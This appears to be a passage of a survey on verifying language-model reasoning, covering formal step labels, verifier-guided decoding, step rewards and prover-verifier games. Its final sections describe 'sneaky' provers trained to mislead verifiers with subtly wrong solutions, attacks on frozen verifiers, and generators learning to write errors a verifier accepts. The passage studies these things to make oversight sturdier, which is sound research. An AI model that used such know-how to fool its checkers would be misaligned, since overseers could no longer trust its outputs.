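When reasoning steps are written in a formal language, programs can label them exactly. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such labels to train process reward models in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, a method they call FoVer. Small language models wrote the steps. Z3, a program that tests logical formulas, labeled deductions in formal logic, and the proof checker Isabelle labeled formal proofs about school word problems. The final set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong.

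Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A". A solution first derives B from "A" and "if A then B", which is valid. It then derives C from "B" and "if A then B". C follows from the premises as a whole, but not from the two statements this step uses. Z3 finds a case in which both statements are true and C is false, so it labels the step incorrect. It checks each step separately, so a step after an error counts as correct if it follows from the statements it uses.

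Kamoi and colleagues then tested the verifiers on reasoning in ordinary language. The baseline was the same language model without the extra training. The first row shows how well the verifiers separate correct from wrong steps in the mathematical solutions of ProcessBench, measured by AUROC, the chance that a correct step scores higher than a wrong one. Guessing scores 50. The other rows give the percentage of problems solved when the verifier picks one of seven solutions.

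| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Trained | Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical steps (AUROC) | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Logic | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Exam questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Three BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

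Both models became about ten points better at telling correct mathematical steps from wrong ones, but their accuracy in choosing solutions to mathematics problems rose by less than two points. The last three rows cover tasks quite unlike the training data. The evidence for transfer to these tasks comes almost entirely from Llama, and none of Qwen's gains on them was statistically significant.

The BIG-Bench Hard tasks include word sorting and tracking shuffled objects. Training raised Llama's score on sorting from 41.6% to 46.8%, and on tracking from 90.0% to 96.0%. Qwen's scores each rose by only 0.8 points. Still, FoVer compares well with training on mathematics. Three other Qwen-based verifiers, trained on mathematical steps and in one case also on code, averaged between 67.1% and 69.3% on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, slightly below the untrained model.

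Training on the two kinds of data separately helps show where the gains come from. Llama's score on school mathematics fell slightly after training on logic alone, from 87.6% to 86.8%, but rose to 90.4% after training on the proofs, probably because they are about similar word problems. Training on either kind of data raised the score from 90.4% to about 96% on a scheduling task, which involves working out when a person could have gone somewhere. Familiar subject matter can't easily explain that gain.

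Exact labels also seem to have made the verifier too strict. In one solution, it gave a step only 0.68 because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which did not harm the answer. A solution's score is its lowest step score, so one such low score can make the system pass over a correct solution.

### Pairs of correct and corrupted traces

FoVer uses mistakes that its generators happen to make, whereas *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) introduces errors deliberately. A program builds a correct chain of logical steps, corrupts one step, and recalculates the later steps as if the corrupted conclusion were true. For most types of error, the program also confirms that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the steps before it. A language model then turns both the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary sentences.

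One of these chains is about a character called London. Its last rule is that exactly one of two statements is true. The first is false, so the second, that London learned to navigate by sound, must be true. The corrupted version treats the rule as "both or neither" and concludes that London did not learn this. A verifier has to apply the rule to notice the error, because either conclusion could be true of a fictional character.

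The later steps agree with the corrupted one, so a verifier also can't find the error by looking for a mismatch between them, as the small models in *The Validation Gap* did. Some corrupted traces contain no false statement, only a conclusion that appears before the step that supports it. In about 6% of the 20,000 training examples, a step is labeled wrong only because it repeats something already established. A verifier trained on these examples therefore learns a particular standard for good reasoning as well as logical validity.

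On seven reasoning benchmarks, choosing among eight solutions with the trained verifier raised the average score from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. With the best verifiers trained on mathematics, the averages were 57.5% and 61.0%. Llama's score rose by ten points on a test of whether one sentence implies another, but by only half a point on a test of tracking objects.

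The comparison with majority voting is less clear for Llama. Chi and Wang report that majority voting averages 57.4%, below their verifier's 59.1%, but the seven majority-vote scores they print average 60.9%. They also print a score of 72.0% for majority voting on the scheduling problems and 60.4% for a perfect selector. At least one of these must be wrong, because no method can beat a perfect selector on the same solutions. For Qwen, the figures are consistent, and the verifier beats majority voting by 61.5% to 54.0%.

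Transfer to mathematics was weak. On ProcessBench, Llama's F1 score, which combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions, rose from 4.1 to 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and to 19.2 after 20,000. A verifier that scores 19.2 is still of little practical use, but the score nearly doubled between the two training sizes, so more data might raise it further.

The study also tested five existing models on finding the first error in each of 100 of its own synthetic traces. Gemini 3.1 did best, with 82.5%, while GPT-5 scored 57.5% and GPT-4o 16.0%. The test didn't include the newly trained verifiers, so it doesn't show whether they learned to find first errors, the skill the training data were designed to teach.

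### Signs of error inside the generator

Instead of reading the trace, a verifier can read the computation that produced it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

1. They replaced one component of each layer with a transcoder, a substitute that approximates the component's output using a small number of active features. Researchers can often relate these features to recognizable concepts.
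2. For each reasoning step, they traced backward from the model's output to find which features and input words had influenced it. The result is a graph of influences.
3. They summarized the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they were connected, and how certain the model was of its output.
4. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

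The features describe the structure of the computation rather than the text of the step. The method outperformed alternatives that used the model's output probabilities or simpler measurements of its activations. Its AUROC was 75.9 on evaluating logical expressions (58.8 for the best alternative), 92.5 on arithmetic (76.5) and 70.2 on school word problems (62.6).

Even on arithmetic, where its results are good, the classifier would produce many false alarms. With a threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, it also flags 37% of correct ones. On logical expressions, it flags 79% of correct steps. Only 0.2% of the steps there are wrong, so among 1,000 steps it would flag about 790 correct ones to catch about two errors.

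Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on each task and applied it to the other two. They found that the signs of error were highly specific to the task, so a pattern that indicates a mistake in arithmetic may not indicate one in logic. They also corrected some of the model's faulty reasoning by changing the activity of individual features, which shows that the signs were more than correlations.

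The error detectors of Sun, Stolfo and Sachan did transfer from bare sums to word problems, but both settings used only addition. The two findings are compatible if models have separate internal mechanisms for different operations and reuse each one across settings.

Zhao and colleagues' method takes too much compute for routine use, and they present it as a research tool. It also needs access to the computation behind each step, so it can't judge a trace when only the text is available.

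### Familiar formats or learned checks

The table orders the experiments roughly by how far the test lies from the training data.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Size of shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Lists of 2–4 words | Lists of 5 or 6 words | Small: length | Solved 45.3%, up from 5%; close to a perfect verifier |
| Yu and colleagues | Numbers of up to 8 digits | 9 or 10 digits | Small: length | Rejected 86.4% of correct steps with one verdict, 18.3% with itemized checks |
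| Yu and colleagues | Sudoku with up to 53 blanks | 54–62 blanks | Small: difficulty | Solved 8.2%, up from 0.7%, with itemized checks |
| Sun, Yu and colleagues | MATH levels 1–3 | All five levels | Medium: difficulty | Solved 52.5%; majority vote 46.0% with fewer samples |
| Zhang and colleagues | School word problems | MATH | Medium: difficulty and topic | Solved 44.6%, up from 28% |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Formal logic and proofs | BIG-Bench Hard | Large: task and format | Llama up 6 points, Qwen up 1 |
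| Chi and Wang | Logic in ordinary language | Mathematical steps | Large: task | F1 of 19.2, up from 4.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One of three tasks | The other two | Large: task | Signs of error mostly specific to the task |

Familiar formats may explain much of the mathematics results. Easy and hard solutions share a style, and a verifier can benefit from cues such as a muddled explanation or an odd-looking answer without following the argument. The classifier's success on abstract algebra is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Such cues are less useful for sorting, where right and wrong answers can contain the same words. A verifier has to compare the words to choose almost perfectly among such answers.

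The style of the solutions can't explain FoVer's gains on the scheduling task, because the training traces were in formal notation and the test traces were in ordinary language. But a pretrained language model may already be able to notice many errors, and the training may mainly teach it to report its judgment as "correct" or "incorrect". Two results support this reading, since Llama did about as well with 10,000 training steps as with 40,000, and either kind of formal data on its own produced most of the average gain. The amount and kind of data would probably have mattered more if the verifier had been learning new ways to check.

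The tiny models of Yu and colleagues, trained from scratch on multiplication or Sudoku, were the only ones in these experiments without general pretraining, so they learned everything they knew about checking from the task itself. The single-verdict multiplication check also failed most clearly, after just one or two extra digits. Larger models might learn a more general rule from the same examples. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers could give a pretrained model and an untrained model of the same size identical step labels for one algorithmic task, then measure false acceptances and false rejections on longer problems and on a second task. If only the pretrained model transferred, the synthetic labels would mostly be drawing out an ability it already had.

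## Experiments with verifiers that guide generation and training

Most of the trained verifiers described so far chose among finished solutions. A verifier can also guide the generator as it writes by scoring each possible next step or token (a word or part of a word). This can stop a bad solution early, but it also makes small errors matter more.

A verifier that lets a fatal token through 1% of the time looks 99% accurate on a test set of separate partial solutions. But when it guides outputs of 100 tokens, only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of them contain no fatal token. Guidance also causes a distribution shift by producing text that the generator rarely writes unaided. *Verify to Amplify* accounts for both effects in its amplification theorem by limiting mistakes per problem and training on guided traces.

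### Brackets and going back

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a process verifier as a function that accepts a partial output exactly when some continuation of it would satisfy the task's rules. The simplest way to use one is token-by-token rejection, which applies the retry procedure from *Verify to Amplify* to single tokens.

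Like retrying whole steps, token-by-token rejection can greatly reduce the number of calls to the generator. Suppose the only correct output is a string of 32 zeros and the generator picks 0 or 1 at random. Token-by-token rejection with a perfect verifier then takes 64 calls on average, compared with about 137 billion for retrying whole strings.

Even a perfect verifier of this kind distorts the distribution of correct outputs, though. Suppose a string of three binary digits is correct if it contains at least one zero. Seven strings qualify, and a random generator that retries whole strings produces each with probability 1/7. With token-by-token rejection, the verifier rejects only a 1 that follows 11, so 110 appears with probability 1/4 and each of the other six strings with probability 1/8.

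Botta and colleagues tested a trained verifier on strings of round and square brackets. A program can check every bracket, but the right closing bracket may depend on one that opened 30 places earlier. They trained a small generator on balanced strings of 32 brackets, of which about 20% were square, and then gave it prefixes in which about 80% were square. The verifier was a single layer that read the generator's internal activations. They trained it on 792 strings, and it judged 93% of 90 held-out strings correctly.

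When this verifier rejects a string, the system deletes the last few brackets, replaces them with the generator's most probable choices and resumes sampling. It can go back only a set number of times. The generator correctly completed 33.1% of beginnings where it had previously gone wrong when working unaided, and 92.1% when the system could go back six brackets up to four times.

With one forced return and no verifier, accuracy was 36.6% when the generator went back one bracket and 79.0% when it went back eight. But the original prompts supplied at least 25 of the 32 brackets, so going back eight must have deleted part of the prompt as well as the generator's own work. That probably made the task easier.

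On the beginnings of 10,000 new bracket sequences, the verifier reduced errors from about 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling. When the generator sampled only from its more probable tokens, errors fell from 240 to 179. This second gain depended on replacing the deleted brackets with the most probable ones. When the system sampled the replacements instead, it made 246 errors, slightly more than the 240 it made without a verifier.

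Most of the verifier's rejections on these prompts were probably false alarms. Only 2.4% of the unaided completions were wrong, so a verifier that wrongly rejects 7% of correct strings would raise about three false alarms for each correct rejection, even with a single check per prompt. A false alarm adds little work if the system only has to rewrite four brackets, but it uses up part of the quota. The quota had run out in all 225 failures that Botta and colleagues examined. They suggest a larger quota, but a verifier with fewer false alarms might help as much.

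### A 10% error on one letter

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) define a process verifier as the expected final reward of a partial output if the generator completes it unaided. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, this score can distinguish more promising partial outputs from less promising ones. If a correct output earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the score is the probability that the completed output is correct. To choose the next token, the system multiplies the generator's probability for each candidate by the verifier's score for the output with that candidate added, then samples in proportion to the products.

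With exact scores, this removes the distortion in the three-digit example. A first digit of 0 scores 1 and a first digit of 1 scores 3/4, so the first digit is 1 with probability 3/7. If it is 1, the prefix 10 scores 1 and the prefix 11 scores 1/2, so the second digit is 1 with probability 1/3. The string 110 then appears with probability 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, as it should.

Trained verifiers only estimate these scores. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the effect of a small error using a generator that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability. An output is correct if it contains no *c*, so a partial output with no *c* and *n* letters still to come has a (2/3)ⁿ chance of ending up correct. Suppose the verifier's score is 10% too high for every partial output that ends in *a*. The score for adding *a* is then 1.1 times the score for adding *b*, so the system chooses *a* with probability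 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, instead of 50%.

Over 100 letters, this bias adds about 2.4 extra a's, which is hard to notice because chance typically moves the count by about five. Over 10,000 letters, it adds 238, which is unmistakable because chance moves the count by only about 50. An output with exactly 5,000 of each letter is then about 85,000 times less likely than it should be.

A test of accuracy would miss this. The verifier still gives every output that contains a c a score of zero, so all the guided outputs are correct, and no score is off by more than 10%. The errors distort only the distribution, meaning how often each correct output appears.

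Delay causes a different problem. If each score reflects every step except the latest, all the candidates for the next step get the same score, so the verifier has no influence on the choice. The score shows whether the choice was good one step later, but a system that only moves forward can't use this information.

A low average error doesn't rule out such failures either. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where every good output starts with a long run of zeros. With 40 binary steps and a run of 20 zeros, the generator produces such a start about once in a million attempts. A verifier can be useless on everything after the 20 zeros and still have an average relative error of about one in a million on the generator's ordinary outputs. They also prove that a small mean squared error is not enough, even when the average includes the outputs the system should produce.

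### A random walk that adds and deletes steps

Their method, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), can delete the latest step at any point. It generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to problems such as logical formulas. From a partial output, the walk chooses among these moves:

- It can add a step, with a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the longer output.
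- It can delete the last step, with a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current output.

In the three-letter example, take a partial output without a c whose true score is v. Adding an a or b raises the true score to 1.5v, and the generator writes each with probability 1/3. Adding b therefore has a weight of 0.5v, while adding a has a weight of 0.55v because its score is inflated. If the output ends in a, its own score is inflated too, so deletion has a weight of 1.1v and a probability of 1.1/2.15 = 51.2%. If it ends in b, the probability of deletion is 1/2.05 = 48.8%. The overrating therefore makes the walk delete a's more often as well as add too many of them.

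These effects cancel exactly in the long run. For any two neighbouring outputs, the walk moves from the shorter to the longer as often as it moves back, so the score of an intermediate output can't favor one direction. How often the walk visits one complete output relative to another therefore depends only on the generator's probabilities for them and their final scores. If the final scores are exact, the walk reaches the right distribution even when the intermediate scores are wrong.

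The guarantee requires every intermediate score to be within a fixed factor of its true value. For an output of H steps, the walk then takes on the order of H² moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. It may stop at an incomplete output, so the system may have to repeat it up to about H times, for a total of about H³ moves. A known modification reduces the total to about H². A system that only moves forward needs H steps, so for an output of 1,000 steps, even the modified walk takes on the order of 1,000 times as much work.

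Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for verifiers whose scores are accurate only on average and whose final scores may be inexact. The average must be taken over the outputs the system should produce, not those the generator usually writes. The walk then understates the probability of most of these outputs by at most a factor proportional to H, whereas the error in the three-letter example can grow exponentially. The bound on the number of moves rises to about H⁵, and that many moves would be too slow for long outputs. The bound may be loose, since they did not try to minimize it.

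### Results on letters, parity and brackets

In the experiments, the walk stops as soon as it reaches a complete output, which saves time but loses the exact guarantee. On the three-letter task, Rohatgi and colleagues trained small networks to predict success and tested outputs of five to ten letters. VGB's outputs came closer to the right distribution than those from forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with output length. The number of moves grew roughly as H², as the theory predicts, when training data was plentiful, but could grow much faster when data was scarce.

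In the parity task, some positions are much harder to score than others. The output consists of blocks of four or five bits. The generator picks every bit in each block except the last at random, then sets the last to 0 if the block has an even number of ones so far and to 1 if it has an odd number. An output is correct if every block ends in 0. If a four-bit block starts with 1, 0, its third bit must therefore be 1, but the output doesn't show whether that bit was right until the fourth bit appears.

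The verifier has to compute the parity of all the free bits to score the output before that last bit. Parity is hard for neural networks to learn by gradually adjusting their weights, because flipping any one bit reverses the answer and no smaller group of bits gives any hint. Once the last bit is there, the verifier only has to read it. The trained verifiers learned the easy positions well before the hard ones.

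With such a verifier, a forward-only system gets each block right half the time, so it completes ten blocks correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. VGB can delete the bad bits and try again from the same block. Once the verifier was past the earliest stages of training, VGB found correct outputs in less time than forward-only sampling, and the gap grew with the number of blocks. This was the only task where backtracking reduced running time.

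For the bracket task, Rohatgi and colleagues reused the code from the earlier bracket study but made round brackets rare. They chose a prefix of 16 round brackets that the generator seldom completed correctly, and sampled 3,000 completions with each method. The "best of" methods apply Best-of-N to each token or block in turn.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
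| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Forward-only sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 tokens | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Forward-only sampling and VGB used the same trained scores, so the difference between 58.0% and 93.2% comes from how each method used them. Error growth therefore depends on both the decoding method and the verifier.

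The table also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure. Always taking the best of eight tokens gave the highest accuracy but only 18 different correct outputs in 3,000 attempts, which is enough for someone who needs one balanced string but not for someone who needs varied test cases. Varied outputs can also follow the wrong distribution. The momentum version, which reverses direction less often, produced many different outputs, but in a separate comparison it was about as far from the correct distribution as forward-only sampling. Ordinary VGB was closer than forward-only sampling on all 12 beginnings in that comparison.

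VGB's accuracy is less impressive if an exact checker can test finished outputs. Forward-only sampling takes 17 steps and is right 58% of the time, so repeating it until the checker accepts an output takes about 29 steps on average. A single VGB output takes 393 steps and may still be wrong. For brackets, an exact checker is a few lines of code. Backtracking is more useful when no exact checker exists, when outputs must appear in the right proportions, or when forward-only sampling almost never succeeds, as in the parity task.

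### Code and ordinary sentences

Both groups also tried writing test cases for a short Python function that adds an item to a list. Botta and colleagues used CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, and counted how many of 800 requested test cases were both correct and different from the others.

| Method | Distinct and correct | Calls to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 66.0% | 38,231 |
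| Trained verifier, going back | 71.4% | 39,443 |
| Best of 2 candidates per line | 68.4% | 39,364 |
| Best of 8 candidates per line | 55.9% | 122,933 |

Going back increased the number of calls by about 3%, and the trained verifier came close to the 71.9% achieved by an exact one. But the gain over using no verifier is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. A verifier that gave random scores reached 66.3%. The gap was larger, 71.0% compared with 60.6%, when the function had a misleading name such as "add".

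Accuracy on held-out partial outputs didn't predict which verifier would guide generation best. Deeper verifiers judged 97% of these outputs correctly, compared with 96% for the single-layer verifier, but generation with them produced a smaller share of distinct correct test cases, between 68.4% and 69.9%. Choosing among eight candidates per line also did worse than choosing between two, and took three times as much computation. The measure counts only distinct test cases, so the stronger selection may have scored lower because it produced more duplicates, as it did with brackets.

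Rohatgi and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a version of the same task with an exact check at the end. VGB came closer than forward-only sampling to the right distribution of list lengths, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods produced about the same mix of data types and number of distinct test cases. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the verifier received the model's activations for only the latest token instead of an average over the whole output.

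In their one test in ordinary language, the model had to write a sentence without the letter e. The verifier needed no training, since it only checked whether an e had appeared. The standard method blocks every token that contains an e and otherwise moves forward, which leads the model to points where no good word is available. One of its sentences includes the phrase "two hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent in most comparisons. A larger language model also assigned them higher probability, and this advantage grew as length increased from 8 to 32 tokens.

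These tests make it plausible that forward-only guidance also distorts ordinary text, but they are weak evidence of how much. They cover one Python function and one English prompt, and only the letter test varied the length. In each test, a program could check exactly whether the output followed the rule. A long argument in ordinary language usually can't be checked this way at the end, so VGB's stronger guarantee would not apply to it.

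### Rewarding checked steps during training

A verifier's scores can also be used to train the generator, as the reward in reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied this with problems that a program builds from a graph. Each node is a quantity, and the links show which other quantities it is calculated from, by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The program then turns the graph into a story about, say, a zoo or a group of schools. The number of operations sets the difficulty.

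In one of these problems, Westhaven has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools, or 8 schools in all. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, or 16. Evervale has 22 schools in total, with two more elementary schools than high schools. If it has x high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2. The program stores every intermediate quantity and can compare a model's written solution with the graph, step by step.

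The models had 100 million parameters and were trained from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer matched the reference solution. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different sizes. On problems with up to 10 operations, this training made the first attempt more reliable but did not increase the share of problems the models solved at least once in 128 attempts.

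By contrast, training on longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the model could reliably solve, also increased the share of problems with 15 to 20 operations that it could solve within 128 attempts. The original model almost always failed on those problems. The largest gain in these experiments was 42%. Using part of the same computing budget for ordinary training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then the rest for reinforcement learning, did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

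The experiments on step rewards used the reward αR_out + (1 − α)R_step, where R_out is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_step is the share of correct steps. With α = 0.2, a solution with a correct answer and 8 of 10 correct steps receives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, while one with a wrong answer and 9 of 10 correct steps receives 0.72. A stricter version gives zero reward unless every step is correct, so both solutions would receive zero.

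When models trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, rewarding the steps as well as the answer raised first-attempt success on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4–5% over rewarding the answer alone. The solutions also contained fewer structural errors, such as missing quantities or wrong dependencies. Part of the gain in success may come from the scoring, which also required correct steps. The step reward therefore trained the models on exactly what was scored, while the answer reward covered only part of it. For this reason, the drop in structural errors is stronger evidence that the reasoning improved than that more answers were correct.

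The step checker in this study was also a program with access to the true graph, so the models couldn't earn credit for a false step by making it look convincing, as they might with a learned verifier. The gains from step rewards therefore show what accurate step labels can do in training, but not whether a learned verifier would stay accurate once a generator is trained against it. Yu and colleagues, whose small models checked their own steps, found that rewards for final answers mostly made those checks more lenient.

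## Experiments with provers that try to persuade the verifier

A learned verifier can be accurate on a generator's ordinary mistakes and still fail once selection or training favors the solutions it accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts one in 1,000 of a generator's wrong solutions. If the generator makes 2,000 independent attempts at a problem it can't solve, the verifier will accept at least one wrong solution with probability 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by teaching the generator to write the kind of wrong solution the verifier accepts every time, so the verifier's average accuracy on ordinary mistakes doesn't limit how often the trained generator can fool it.

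Researchers therefore borrow stricter definitions from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. Completeness means that for every correct answer, some prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means that on any problem, no prover can convince the verifier of a wrong answer with more than a small fixed probability.

The evidence for soundness varies in strength. A proof of soundness covers every possible argument. If a verifier withstands one trained adversary, this shows only that a particular training run, with its own starting model, reward and number of steps, found no weakness. If it withstands a larger search, this shows that none of the candidates tried fooled it. For example, if 2,048 independent candidates include no accepted wrong solution, one can be 95% confident that this generator writes such solutions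 less than about 0.15% of the time, but another generator might write them far more often.

### A certificate that a simple program can check

Some algorithmic tasks allow a proof of soundness. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to supply a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the numbers 4 and −5 can serve as a certificate. A program then needs only two checks:

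1. 18 divides both numbers, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18. It is therefore a common divisor.
2. 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides this result, so no common divisor is larger than 18.

A wrong answer fails with any certificate. For example, 36 fails because it doesn't divide 198. The number 9 divides both 252 and 198, but every sum of their multiples is a multiple of 18, so no certificate can produce 9. The program never has to find the divisor itself, and its soundness error is zero if the code has no bugs. Bézout's identity guarantees that a certificate exists for every pair of numbers, which gives completeness.

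The model had 6.3 million parameters and worked with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and certificates, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, certificates and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

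The model in the second row was right almost every time but failed to prove 39% of its correct answers, so someone who trusted only proved answers would discard them. Intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the certificate by repeated division, closed most of this gap between correct and proved answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever the program accepted its certificate, also helped but took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other methods.

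All of these failures concern completeness, the model's ability to prove its answers. This is measured as an average over inputs like those in training. The program rejects every wrong answer on any input, however badly the model trains. The method also needs a separate model for each task and a known form of proof for that task. For most reasoning, there is no known short proof that a program could check.

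### A game between two small networks

If nobody can write a sound verifier by hand, one option is to train one against an adversary. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the verifier for giving the right answer and the prover for getting a "yes", regardless of the right answer. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the right answer is yes and tries to mislead it when the right answer is no.

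The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any difference between the prover's true and false claims to reject the false ones. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, it needs a rule that works against the prover's best reply. Anil and colleagues prove that, when a perfect rule is available, the equilibria of this version (pairs of strategies that neither side has a reason to change) are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Their experiments also aimed at a weaker kind of equilibrium that is easier to compute, in which the verifier may ignore the prover.

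The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the prover sees a single bit, 0 or 1, and sends one of 16 symbols. It can't send "1" when the bit is 0, or "0" when the bit is 1, but the other 14 symbols are always allowed. The verifier sees only the symbol and has to name the bit, so the sound rule is to answer 1 only on receiving "1". In the second task, a 10 × 10 image of red and blue squares contains one plus sign. The verifier has to name the colour of the plus but can look at only part of the image, and the prover suggests where. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when the plus was the colour it was arguing for, and otherwise the location of the most similar-looking patch.

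The verifier may have reached high accuracy during training without checking anything, by learning to recognize a pattern in its own prover's messages, such as a symbol that this prover sends only with false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further, and they used an optimizer to adjust the message directly to bring the verifier's output as close as possible to "yes".

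The frozen verifiers accepted every true claim and scored 1.0 for precision against both attacks, except for 0.99 against optimized messages on the image task. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0. These figures are probably the share of false claims rejected, because the table captions call the measure specificity, and a verifier that accepts all the true claims can't have a precision of zero in the usual sense. If so, the verifiers from cooperative training accepted every claim. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that false proofs could still exist but be hard to find.

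### School mathematics with a helpful and a sneaky prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, brought the game to language models at OpenAI. Their provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family, and the problems were school word problems from GSM8K and similar synthetic ones. In the main experiment, the verifier had used a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has three steps:

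1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher. The final answer decides which are right.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning on other problems. A prompt tells it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful role earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for wrong ones.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models restart from their original weights.

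By round 3, the wrong solutions that scored well were much harder to spot. In one problem, Tom and Jerry need to paint 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the cost. The sneaky solution's only mistake is calculating 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads it to conclude that they need four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

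Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifiers and trained new provers only to fool them, using three different rewards and up to 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after round 0, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. The verifiers also got better at choosing among many solutions when half were correct, so a more accurate prover doesn't fully explain the improvement. These results show that fooling the verifier took more training, but Kirchner and colleagues describe their set of attacks as far from complete, and their definition of soundness covers only provers of the same kind as the helpful one.

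The results of the game depend on the relative size of the prover and verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

Early in training, a very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly, so here too the verifier could score well by recognizing style. By the last round, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. With a different reward, which prioritized whether the answer was right or wrong over persuasiveness, the two styles stayed distinct and the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool.

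### The cost of solutions that are easier to check

Kirchner and colleagues also wanted solutions that people could check. As a comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate prover, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. With the helpful prover from the game, the contractors' speed and accuracy improved each round and ended about where they had been before any training. That prover also solved more problems than it had at the start.

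The evidence on the helpful prover is fairly solid, since it comes from 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgments. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their results.

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only to give correct answers, a loss known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other.

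They propose separating solving from explaining, which Kirchner and colleagues had suggested as future work. They first train a solver only for right answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution to make it easier to check but must keep the solver's answer. The translator is rewarded for convincing the verifier when that answer is right and penalized for doing so when it is wrong. A sneaky version of the translator argues for a wrong answer, and is given the right one so that it can avoid it.

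Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an old and weak model, for the solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0%, the translator 56.9% and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly have been lower than the solver's. The prover from the ordinary game may have scored much lower partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

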